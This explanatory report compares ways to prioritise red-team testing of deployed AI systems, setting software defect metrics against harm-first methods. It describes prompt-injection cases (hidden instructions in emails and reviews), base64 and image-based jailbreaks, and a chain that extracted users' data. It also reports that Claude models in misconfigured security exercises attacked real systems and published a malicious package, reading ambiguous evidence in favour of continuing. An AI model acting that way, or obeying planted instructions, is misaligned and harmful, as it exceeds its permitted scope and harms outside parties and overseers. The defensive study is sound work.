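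Their follow-up figures are an even better test. By late July 2007, developers had changed 149 components in response to new advisories. Of these, 81 had had a security fix before 4 January and 68 had not. The 81 came from a group of 424 previously vulnerable components, so 19% of that group needed a fix again, compared with about 0.7% of the other 10,028 components (assuming the total number stayed about the same). A team that tested only the 424 would have covered 54% of the newly fixed components by testing 4% of all components, a lift of about 13.

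A past vulnerability strongly predicted another, although most components that had one didn't need a new fix in those months. A list of past vulnerabilities would have missed the 46% of newly fixed components that had no earlier one. Imports can help find those, because a model can use them to score a component with no security record. The repeat fixes may partly reflect closer scrutiny after the first vulnerability, or incomplete first repairs.

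#### Crash reports as a map of exposure

Another approach is to ask which code an attacker can reach. Security engineers call this code the attack surface, meaning all the paths by which untrusted data can enter or leave a system. Mapping it by hand takes a lot of expert time. In *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, Theisen, Herzig and colleagues estimated it for Windows 8 from crash reports. When a program crashes, the computer can record a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running. If a user's activity caused the crash, an attacker may be able to reach those functions too. The researchers therefore counted every binary that appeared in such a trace as part of the attack surface, leaving out crashes caused by faulty hardware.

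| Source of the traces | Share of binaries | Share of known vulnerabilities | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in ordinary programs | 40.2% | 66.7% | 1.7 |
| Crashes in the kernel, the core of the system | 7.1% | 40.6% | 5.7 |
| Crashes from fuzzing, which feeds in random or malformed data | 0.9% | 14.9% | 17 |
| Ordinary programs and kernel combined | 48.4% | 94.6% | 2.0 |

(The combined share of binaries is slightly larger than its two parts added together, so at least one of these figures must be a little off.)

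The combined list is most useful for deciding what to leave until later. A team could put off testing half of the binaries and still cover nearly 95% of the known vulnerabilities. For a team with less time, the kernel list looks better, because it covers 41% of the vulnerabilities with 7% of the binaries. The fuzzing result is harder to interpret because Microsoft uses fuzzing to discover vulnerabilities, and some of these crashes may be how it found the ones counted here.

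Crash traces helped much less when Theisen and colleagues used them to narrow down the code for a prediction model. Recall for binaries rose from 7% to 10%, with precision unchanged at 50%. For source files, recall rose from 2% to 5% and precision from 50% to 69%. They caution that the list can cover only code that has appeared in a recorded crash, and that a change to the code or its settings can expose something previously out of reach.

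Ranking by exposure would put the shop's refund tool near the top of the list, because anyone who can message the assistant may be able to trigger the tool, even if no programmer has changed it this year. But the assistant may never crash when it refunds too much, so the team would have to trace exposure through its logs of messages and tool calls.

Some evidence also supports combining churn with security information. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a model for a large Cisco system that used churn, size, faults found in inspections, and warnings from a tool that scans code for security problems. The 18.6% of components it ranked highest contained 75.6% of the vulnerabilities, a lift of about 4.

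### Old vulnerabilities and recent changes

Testing only what has changed since the last visit saves time, but it works best when people find and fix vulnerabilities soon after they are introduced. *Continuous, Effort-Aware Prediction of Software Security Defects* (Stuckman, 2015) found that they often don't. It traced 126 vulnerabilities in two web applications, phpMyAdmin (a database management tool) and Moodle (an online course platform), back to the changes that introduced them. The median time between the release of the vulnerable code and the fix was 871 days, or nearly two and a half years. The longest was 3,993 days, almost eleven years.

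Other projects show similar delays. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) studied open-source software. TU Darmstadt's announcement of the study, *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*, gives an average vulnerability lifetime of four years across 11 projects. The average was about two years in Chromium, the open-source base of the Chrome browser, and seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, another large study, found that half of the vulnerabilities stayed unfixed for more than a year.

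On any given day, the share of long-lived vulnerabilities in a system is higher than these lifetimes suggest. If one vulnerability lasts ten days and another lasts a thousand, a team that tests the system on a random day is a hundred times as likely to find the second one present. A red team testing a system for the first time should therefore expect many of its vulnerabilities to be older than the latest release.

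Old code isn't necessarily more dangerous per line. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that vulnerable code tends to have a shorter life than other code. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues found that the OpenBSD operating system and Firefox became less vulnerable with age, although their developers weren't necessarily writing more secure code. Recent changes therefore still deserve attention, but they are too narrow a scope for the whole test.

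Churn can also lead a team to an old vulnerability. Stuckman found that programmers had nearly always modified the vulnerable code several times, and sometimes reorganised it extensively, before anyone fixed it. A team that reads the whole file whenever part of it changes gets another chance to find what earlier testers missed. Reading only the changed lines can miss a vulnerability that has built up gradually. According to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, at least four commits contribute to a vulnerability on average. Developers usually fix a vulnerability by adding more thorough input checks, which the refund tool also needs.

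Stuckman compared the two strategies by simulating teams that could read a fixed number of lines. One team read risky changes as programmers made them, while the other waited and read risky files in a single late release. His models distinguished vulnerable code from safe code better for changes than for files. But programmers often rewrite the same code, so the team that followed changes had far more to read. The changes leading up to phpMyAdmin 3.1.0 came to about 313,000 lines, while the release itself had about 110,000.

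In simulations on phpMyAdmin, reading files found more vulnerabilities than reading changes for the same effort, but reading changes found them earlier, often before anyone outside the project did. In Moodle, the difference in the total found was smaller, and when reviewers could read more code, reading changes found at least as many of the vulnerabilities that outsiders hadn't already reported. The simulations assumed that reviewers would notice every vulnerability in the code they read, and the models had trained on other parts of the same history, so a real team would probably do worse with either strategy.

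The rankings were also unstable. When Stuckman retrained the file model for phpMyAdmin with a different random starting point, on average only 4.6 of the ten vulnerabilities it found most easily were the same, compared with 3.2 expected by chance. The model's overall performance varied much less. A low place in one ranking is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe, and a team that repeats its tests would do better to vary the ranking than to test the same top twenty files each time.

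## How do AI red teams decide what to probe first?

In published methods, AI red teams mostly choose targets based on what harm a failure could do and who might want to cause it. A change to the system is mainly a reason to test again. Microsoft's red team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* explains how the team picks its targets.

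### Working back from the harm

Microsoft's team describes an attack in five parts: the system, the actor (such as a criminal or an ordinary user), the actor's methods, the weakness that lets those methods work, and the impact. In one example, a scammer sends an email containing a hidden instruction to someone who uses an AI assistant to summarise emails. The assistant follows the instruction and shows the user a malicious link, because language models often have trouble distinguishing a developer's instructions from a user's data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install harmful software.

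The team starts its planning with the last stage of an attack, its impact. It lists possible real-world harms, then works back to how someone could cause them. Considering what the system can do and where people use it helps the team list these harms. The same language model could help a novelist write fiction or a hospital summarise patient records, and a failure at the hospital could do far more damage.

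For the shop's assistant, the list might include losing money, revealing someone's orders and insulting a customer. The assistant can lose money because it can call the refund tool, and anyone can type in its public chat. Working back from that loss, the team might find three routes. A customer could ask for a refund of more than they paid, claim to be staff, or plant an instruction in a product review. Each route is a test unit, and the team would test all three before the tone of the replies, which a churn ranking might put first.

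Users may cause a failure without meaning any harm. Microsoft's team therefore also plays ordinary users, including people in distress who ask a chatbot for advice. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* says harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it deliberately. A team that considered only fraudsters might never test what happens when an honest customer types the wrong order number.

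A red team that works from a list of harms tests only for harms someone thought to list, and Microsoft's team finds it hard to anticipate real-world harms. A ranking by churn or past faults can point to a component before anyone has imagined what might go wrong there, so it is worth trying one alongside the list.

### Attacks that need an ability the model lacks

Some attacks can't work on some models. For example, an attacker can encode a forbidden request in base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and hope that the model will decode it and comply. A large model may be able to do this, but a small one may not understand the encoding. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* calls the small model "capability constrained" and concludes that testing it with advanced encodings would probably waste resources. Similarly, a small model with only a rudimentary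 knowledge of biological weapons may not need tests for that risk.

The shop's team could check for this by giving the model a few harmless sentences in base64. If 40 of its 200 planned attacks depend on base64 and the model can't decode any of the sentences, the team can replace those 40 with other attacks. Failing the check doesn't prove that the model can't decode base64, though. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets new AI laws, treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound, because better techniques may later reveal more capability in the same model.

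Greater ability can also make a model easier to attack. When Microsoft's team tested the company's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may make it more likely to follow malicious instructions. If the shop's supplier brings in a stronger model, the base64 attacks should go back on the list, even if only one line of the shop's own code has changed.

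Testing sometimes contradicts what a team would expect from a model's abilities and training. In tests, the refusals and jailbreak resistance of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, even though Microsoft did the final stage of their training, which includes safety training, only in English. Microsoft's team also tried a variety of techniques on another model, which accepted images as well as text, and found that the image input was much more vulnerable than the text input. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the team wrote the instructions on an image. A team that commits to a ranking too early could miss a weakness like this, so it makes sense to spread some of the first tests widely.

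### Threat models from cybersecurity

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what resources they have and how they usually work. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* proposes that AI red teams adopt the structured threat models that cybersecurity teams already use. Before testing, the team estimates how valuable each asset is to its owner and how likely someone is to attack it. It profiles each kind of attacker, using reports of real attacks and the system's telemetry, the automatic record of how people use it. The team then chooses targets by weighing harm against likelihood, and updates the profiles as new information arrives.

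The shop's logs might show that dozens of people a month claim refunds for orders they never placed, and that nobody has ever sent a message in base64. The most likely attacker would be a casual fraudster with no technical skill, who would try lying first. Microsoft's team also prioritizes simple techniques, because real attackers are more likely to use them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool an AI that detects phishing (fake pages that steal passwords). The attackers relied on easy tricks, such as cropping images or stretching a company's logo.

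Like a list of past faults, telemetry can't record an attack that nobody has tried, and a new product has no logs at all. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* therefore allows speculative threat models, as long as they are realistic.

The system's owner also has a say in these choices. In cybersecurity, the red team and the owner agree on rules of engagement, which set the scope of the test and the threats that matter most. If the shop's managers exclude the payment system for fear of disrupting sales, the team won't test the refund tool, however high it ranks.

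According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, AI red teams seldom plan what to probe before they start testing. The paper draws on an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red-teaming. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, but none reported a planning stage before the test, a scan of the system or an analysis of its vulnerabilities. The cybersecurity papers covered more of these stages, but none described an attack on an AI component. The review covers only published work, and teams inside companies may plan more than their papers show.

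Critics have similarly complained that jailbreak researchers often try to raise the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, without asking whether an attacker could find the same material through a web search. An increase from 85% to 90% may make no difference to anyone's safety.

Some researchers object that AI differs too much from other software for cybersecurity methods to suit it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* replies that attackers take the easiest route, whether through the model or ordinary code. But it acknowledges that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, such as a missing input check, while AI models fail in ways that people don't predict. This is a problem for threat modelling, because a team can't easily estimate the likelihood of a failure it doesn't expect. It may be a bigger problem for defect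 metrics, which point to the places where programmers have probably made mistakes.

### The whole system as well as the model

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also criticises current practice for concentrating on the model. It proposes testing both the model and the whole system, with the system tests running from the first idea for a product to its retirement. At the start, the people responsible for the product should say what it must never do, which would give a red team a list of harms to work back from. During design, the red team should ask how components might interact unexpectedly and how someone could corrupt the data passing between them.

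One of Microsoft's operations shows why those interactions matter. The team used prompts in a language with little training data to find the names of a system's internal functions. It then planted an instruction that made the model write a script to run those functions, and the script extracted users' private data. A team that tested only the model could have found the first weakness and dismissed it as minor, since revealing a few function names does little harm by itself.

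The most serious weakness may also lie outside the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes an AI video service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common tool for processing video. An attacker could upload a specially made file to reach internal resources through the service. Churn would probably have been a poor guide here, since the danger came from nobody updating the component. A check against public lists of known vulnerabilities, which are a kind of past-fault record, would have had a better chance of finding the problem.

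Scores for separate components can understate or overstate a system's risk. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* points out that components that are safe individually can be vulnerable in combination, and that a secure system can contain insecure components if the right controls surround them. The shop's model may be easy to fool, but if the refund tool can't pay more than the price of the order, fooling the model won't get anyone an oversized refund.

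### When a change calls for new tests

Companies that build leading models also have rules about when to reassess a model. These rules are the closest thing in their safety policies to code churn.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called, from October 2024, for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training (Anthropic, 2026). Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both gives a fourfold increase. The time limit had been three months, but Anthropic (2026) explains that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

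The version in force since July 2026 relies more on judgement. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and separately analyses any model it releases that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already assessed. It also analyses a model that only its staff use, within 30 days, if it decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

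OpenAI's rules are similar. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI may run a lighter set of evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have materially changed. For models that fall under the EU's AI Act, it will update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the case for calling the risks acceptable. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or connections that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

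OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Only the first of OpenAI's three examples resembles churn. The second is closer to exposure, because connecting an unchanged model to a payment system gives attackers a new target. The third is a measure of past faults. A shop that watched only for new model versions would miss the change when its own developers added the refund tool.

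These triggers help a company decide when to test, but not where. Nagappan and Ball could rank Windows binaries because each binary had its own churn figures. A fourfold increase in effective compute is one figure for an entire model, and it would be the same whether the model had become more dangerous in chemistry, in persuasion or in neither.

The companies choose where to look mainly by category of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry. The newer framework covers cyberattacks, weapons capable of mass harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Within the weapons category, OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations because biological threats could be more severe. This is impact-first selection again, and it too misses harms that nobody has listed.

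Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found this gap across the industry in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and most scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores reflect written commitments, so actual practice may be better, and some companies have since revised their frameworks. Still, a change to a model could trigger a new round of tests that only check for the same risks as before.

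The shop can't rely on its supplier's triggers either, because they concern catastrophes. OpenAI's definition of a severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. An update that makes the model slightly more likely to accept a customer's claim to be staff could cost the shop a lot of money without coming near that threshold.

### How these methods compare with defect metrics

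| Method | Information it needs | What it estimates | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working back from harm | The system's abilities and uses | Which failures would matter most | Microsoft's case studies |
| Checking capabilities | What the model can do | Whether an attack could work at all | Examples from Microsoft's tests |
| Threat modelling | Attacker profiles, logs, value of assets | Which serious attacks are likely | Long use in cybersecurity, but no trial in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* |
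| Change triggers | Computing, time, new abilities, incidents | When old test results are out of date | Company policies, with no accuracy figures |
| Defect metrics | Code, edit history, past faults | Where faults are likely | Precision, recall and lift for ordinary software |

Defect metrics have been tested much more strictly than the other methods, but only on ordinary software. They are also easier to repeat, because teams with the same edit history will calculate the same churn but may imagine different attackers. However, a team can work back from harm on the day a product launches, before the product has any history to measure.

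No published study appears to have tested whether starting from impact finds more failures than probing in another order. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends starting from impact as more likely to produce useful findings, but this advice rests on the team's experience, not on a comparison with random selection, a churn ranking or any other method. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues for threat modelling without testing it against an alternative. In 2026 Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, but according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), this was a comparison of ways to attack the same safeguards, not of different orders for probing targets.

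The nearest evidence comes from Meta's code freezes, where experts' lists of important code would have caught fewer incidents than a model that scored files. The parallel is loose because a red team that starts from a possible harm also works out how someone could cause it.

Counting failures would also be unfair to an impact-first team. If it finds one way to empty the shop's refund account while another team finds ten ways to make the assistant rude, the first team's finding matters more to the shop. A fair trial would give both teams equal time and record how many failures each found and how serious each failure was.

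## Which parts of a deployed AI system are enough like code for the evidence to apply?

Defect metrics have a long record on ordinary software, and a deployed AI system contains plenty of such software. The shop's refund tool is a file with an edit history, which is as informative as any other program's. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are different because no programmer edits them line by line. Whether the evidence applies to the other layers depends on what the software studies needed to rank anything.

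### What a location metric needs

The software studies don't set out their requirements as a list, but four conditions follow from how researchers built their data.

A ranking can only include units that someone has listed, and the researchers could list theirs. Nagappan and Ball had 2,465 binaries, and Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues had 65 standard metrics for every source file in each release they studied.

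Churn measures edits to a unit, so it can point to a bug only if the mistake entered through those edits. AI failures can also come from decisions made long before anyone wrote code, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes, and a unit's edit history doesn't record those decisions.

Researchers could trace each failure to a unit, usually by treating the file that developers changed to fix it as the faulty one. Without a way to trace failures to units, a team can't count each unit's past faults or check whether it ranked the units well.

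Rahman and Devanbu's models could predict faults in a later release only because the kinds of files that had faults in one release tended to have them in the next.

The evidence on churn applies only where all four conditions hold. The evidence on complexity and past-fault counts can apply without the link between edits and faults, because those metrics don't depend on who changed what. The table applies the conditions to each layer. Its verdicts are inferences, since no published study appears to have tested defect metrics layer by layer.

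| Layer | Can a team list the units? | Do faults enter through edits to them? | Can a team trace a failure to one? | Do past patterns persist? | Does the software evidence apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code and tool connectors | Yes | Mostly, but updates to other people's code also cause faults | Usually, once someone has fixed it | Probably, as in other software | Yes |
| Configuration and permissions | Yes, with some searching | Often, but a setting can be wrong from the first day | Usually | Probably | Largely, though churn misses old settings |
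| System prompt | Yes, but instructions affect one another | Partly, because a new model can break an unedited prompt | Sometimes, by removing lines and retesting | Only until the model changes | In part |
| Retrieved documents | Only in a closed collection | Through new documents, including an attacker's | Often, if the logs are good | For sources more than for single documents | Weakly |
| Model weights | Only as numbers or layers | Training can change most of them at once | Not reliably | Unknown | No |

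### Ordinary code and tool connectors

Many AI applications run on an agent framework, ready-made code that connects a model to tools, memory and other agents. In *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026) examined 409 fixed bugs in five of these frameworks and recorded which part the developers had repaired.

| Part of the framework | Share of bugs | Share of fixes that included a test |
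|---|---|---|
| Connection to the model, including prompts and output parsing | 25% | 47% |
| Coordination of agents and tasks | 20% | 66% |
| Tools and code execution | 15% | 61% |
| Memory, retrieval and data | 14% | 45% |
| Runtime and logging | 13% | 31% |
| Documentation | 13% | 0% |

About 52% of the bugs were general programming mistakes, such as forgetting to handle a particular case. Defect metrics have predicted this kind of mistake in other software. Another 22% were specific to agents. In one of these, AutoGen sent several system messages to a Gemini model, which responded only to the last one. The developers fixed this by merging the messages, so the fault had a specific location in the code even though it depended on one model's behavior.

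Zhang and colleagues call the layer that connects to the model the most bug-prone, but they didn't adjust their bug counts for the amount of code, so that layer may simply have more code. The low share of fixes with tests is a separate reason to look there, since a fault without a test can return unnoticed.

Every bug in the study was also bound to have a location in the code, because the study included only bugs that developers had fixed in the framework's core. It excluded what it calls task-level failures, in which an agent fails although its code works as intended. A customer who talks the shop's assistant into a refund may cause that kind of failure. The 409 bugs show that the code layers contain faults that metrics could help find, but they can't show what share of an AI system's failures begin there.

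Bugs are harder to trace to a component in the applications that developers build on these frameworks. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,268 posts and code samples about agent bugs. Among those from Stack Overflow, 57.1% of the bugs were in the agent core rather than in parts such as tools or memory, so that label is too broad to use for ranking. In the larger GitHub projects, the exact component was often hard to identify. Symptoms helped somewhat, since two-thirds of endless loops came from the planning component and 53% of cases in which the agent forgot the conversation came from its memory.

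#### Faults between components

Tool connectors raise a different problem, because many of their faults are in how two programs work together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as the shop's refund function, and the host is the application that uses them. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) classified 407 issues from projects that provide MCP servers. About 32% of the fault labels concerned how the server worked with its tools, 29% how it worked with the host, 27% the server's own settings and environment, and only 5% general programming.

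We can't learn much from that last figure about how often MCP servers have ordinary bugs, because Taraghi and colleagues started with 3,282 bug reports and selected the one in eight that had to do with MCP, which filtered out most of the ordinary ones. Their results are more useful for choosing test units. If faults cluster where a server connects to its host, a team should rank each connection and count changes on both sides of it.

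A measure of churn should also count updates to outside libraries. Of the 49 faults that involved a server's dependencies, about 16% came from a new version that broke something that had worked. This could happen even if the server's own code hadn't changed. Infrequent updates don't guarantee safety either, as the outdated FFmpeg showed.

*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) analyses 833 fault discussions from 473 projects. It reports a type of fault that matters for permissions, in which a server accepts a setting but doesn't enforce it. The shop could set a refund limit of 100 pounds, see no error, and still have no limit. Since the server starts normally, the quickest way to check the limit is to request a refund of 101 pounds.

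### A language model as the ranker

Error messages can lead a developer to the wrong component. *LIDL* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an assistant "what can you do?" and it searched the web for an answer. This behaviour suggested a fault in the code that chooses between agents, but the actual cause was a missing prompt describing the assistant's abilities.

LIDL uses a language model to trace such failures. It maps how a project's code, prompts and configuration files connect, then picks out suspicious files. The model scores each one from 1 to 10 according to whether repairing that file alone would remove the failure. LIDL's top three files included a faulty one for 77% of 146 real defects, compared with 64% for the best of seven other methods. It put a faulty line in its top three for 65% of defects in prompts and context, and for 50% of those in tool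 connections. Prompt faults therefore needn't be harder to locate than code faults once somebody has reported the failure. However, Tan and colleagues chose these 146 defects from 938, and one reason they dropped a defect was that its location was unclear.

A model that reads files has some advantages over churn. It needs no edit history, it can read prompts and settings as well as code, and it might notice that the refund function never checks the price of the order. But LIDL starts from a description of a failure, and a red team is looking for failures that nobody has described. The team would have to ask the model which files an attacker could exploit, a broader question that Tan and colleagues didn't test. They compared LIDL with seven other methods, none of which ranks files by churn.

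Meta's study of risky code changes is the closest comparison between a language model and churn. The language model caught more incidents than a regression that drew partly on relative churn, but Meta had trained it on the company's own past incidents, which most red teams couldn't do. Without such training, a model may flag nearly everything, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the Python faults. A team that wants to use a model's scores should first test the model on known faults, with the fixes hidden.

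### Configuration and permissions

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse or inconsistent answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic traced the problem to three faults outside the models. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Misconfigured servers corrupted some text from three models. A hidden bug in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

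Each of the three faults was in a specific place that engineers could repair, but anyone testing Claude from outside would have seen only strange answers and might well have blamed the model. The symptoms differed between hardware platforms, and Anthropic described "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". The server fault began on 25 August, and on 12 September Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, that it had found the root causes. Even a fault in a specific place therefore took up to two and a half weeks to trace.

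Churn would probably have helped locate some of these faults more than others. The server misconfiguration had a definite start date, so a list of recent configuration changes would have been a sensible place to look. The compiler bug existed before it caused visible trouble, and a team that ranked only its own recent edits could easily have missed it.

#### A misconfigured test and the models' conduct

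A configuration fault can also expose a second fault that lies outside the configuration. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to retrieve a secret from a target machine. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

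A ranking of settings could find a fault like the open internet connection. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had kept the models off the internet as intended. One outside partner had built all the exercises, so after the first discovery, a simple count of past faults by supplier would have ranked the partner's other tests first. Churn might not have helped, since the earliest incident dated from January 2026 and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

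The misconfiguration gave the models access to real systems, but it doesn't explain what they did there. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company, assumed it was within the scope of the exercise, and attacked it. An internal research model stopped when it realised its environment was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

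In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The September assessment withdrew that description and identified two faults in the models' conduct. They interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and they pursued the task recklessly. Closing the connection removes the opportunity for such incidents but doesn't correct either fault. In a simulated exercise based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time.

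Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't revealed the risk of conduct this serious. They had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. No setting's edit history would have shown that the tests lacked this type of situation.

For settings and permissions, past faults look like a safer guide than churn. If the shop gave the refund tool access to its main bank account on the first day and never edited that permission, churn would not reveal the mistake. The software evidence is also less settled for this part of the system, since infrastructure scripts are a reported exception to the usual advantage of process metrics such as churn. A team can often list every permission and test each one at its limit, which makes ranking less necessary.

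### The system prompt

A prompt has lines, versions and authors, so a team can calculate its churn as easily as a program's. Editing a prompt can also introduce faults. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, three changes caused a month of complaints about its coding assistant. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, a deliberate choice that users disliked. Later that month, it released code meant to clear old reasoning from an idle session once, but the code kept clearing it on every turn. In April, it added a length limit to the system prompt, which made the assistant's code worse.

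The three faults were in a setting, a piece of code and a prompt, and a dated edit introduced each one. A list of recent changes would have included all three, presumably among many others. Several weeks of testing had shown no problem with the length limit. Anthropic traced the limit's effect by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

This method can trace a prompt fault to a particular line, but it is laborious. If the shop's prompt has 60 lines and the team tests each version 200 times, removing one line at a time takes 12,000 runs. Lines can also cause faults in combination, as Anthropic's length limit did with other changes to the prompt. Testing the removal of every pair of lines in the shop's prompt would take 1,770 versions and 354,000 runs. A bug in a function can depend on other functions too, but programming languages give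 developers ways to isolate functions from each other, whereas a model processes the whole prompt at once.

Prompt faults made up about 6% of recorded bugs in the study by Islam and colleagues. Bug records probably undercount them, because an assistant that is slightly too generous with refunds is harder to notice than a crash, and people may never report it. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* describes prompt writing as often trial and error, so frequent edits to a prompt may also reflect careful tuning.

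A larger difficulty is that a prompt's behaviour can change even when its text stays the same. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code before each model release because every model behaves slightly differently. If the shop's supplier replaces the model overnight, the system prompt has zero churn, but its past faults may no longer be a reliable guide. The team could treat the prompt and the model version as one unit and start a new fault count whenever either changes, keeping the old count as weaker evidence.

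### Retrieved documents

The code that searches documents is ordinary code, and it accounts for some of the memory and retrieval bugs in the framework study. The documents are harder to rank. The shop can list its own help pages and count the edits to each, and a recently rewritten refund policy is worth testing. If the assistant searches the open web, though, the shop can't list every page there.

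An attacker also needs only one document. Suppose the shop has 5,000 product reviews and someone adds one that contains a hidden command. It has the same churn as any other new review and no past faults, so neither measure singles it out. It is better to rank sources than individual documents. Anyone can write a review, but only staff can edit a help page, so testers should start with reviews even if staff edit the help pages every day. This approach ranks sources by exposure and uses churn as a secondary signal for documents that the shop controls.

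Tracing can work well here. If the logs record which passages the model received, the team can remove one, repeat the request and see whether the failure goes away.

### Model weights

Training can make many small adjustments to most of a model's weights. A team could measure how much each weight changed, but a single weight doesn't perform a distinct task the way a refund function does, and one behaviour may depend on a great many weights.

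Researchers have used a method called causal tracing to try to find where a model stores particular knowledge. It disrupts the model's processing of a question, then restores normal activity at one point at a time to see where this brings back the right answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that causal tracing gave no insight into which layer of the model would be best to edit when replacing one fact with another. Edits could succeed in layers other than the ones it identified.

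Later work is more encouraging about some ways of locating knowledge. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues found that edits lasted better when they targeted the components a model uses to look up a fact than when they targeted components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. Both studies started with knowledge the researchers had already chosen, whereas a red team doesn't yet know which behaviour it is looking for.

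The team also couldn't work out what to type from a location inside the model. Suppose researchers traced the assistant's weakness for insistent customers to its twentieth layer. Developers with access to the weights might monitor that layer or try to alter it, but testers can only send messages to the assistant as a whole. They need to know which requests trigger the weakness and how many complaints it takes.

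Anthropic searched training data and earlier models for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The behaviour appeared during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, but it didn't become more common as that training went on.

For failures in the model's behaviour, types of request make better test units than groups of weights. The shop's team can list these types, record which type each successful attack belonged to, and check whether the same types fail again after an update. These records could form the basis of a past-fault metric, though a type of request has no lines of code to count and no edit history.

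## Does the amount of change to a model or prompt predict where its behaviour fails?

A type of request has no edit history, so a team that wants something like code churn for the assistant's behaviour could instead measure changes to the prompt and the model that handle the request. There are at least four ways to do this.

| Measure | How a team would calculate it | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
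| Lines changed in the prompt | Count the added, altered and deleted lines | Marketing rewrites 3 of 60 lines, or 5% |
| Training examples added | Count the examples in the latest round of training | The supplier trains the model on 5,000 new conversations |
| Distance moved in the weights | Compare each weight before and after training | Only the supplier can calculate it |
| Prediction churn | Run both versions on the same inputs and count the outputs that differ | 40 of 1,000 old messages now lead to a different decision, or 4% |

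The first three measure the edit itself, and prediction churn measures its effect. Software churn also measures the edit, but it was measured separately for each Windows binary. A three-line change to a prompt can affect any type of request. The size of an edit may help a team decide whether to test a new version, but the team can't use it to rank request types without a way to connect the edit to particular requests.

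### Small edits to Grok's prompt

Two failures of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, show that the subject of an edit can be a very poor guide to what to test. It is the obvious guide, so a team that changes an instruction about gift cards tests questions about gift cards.

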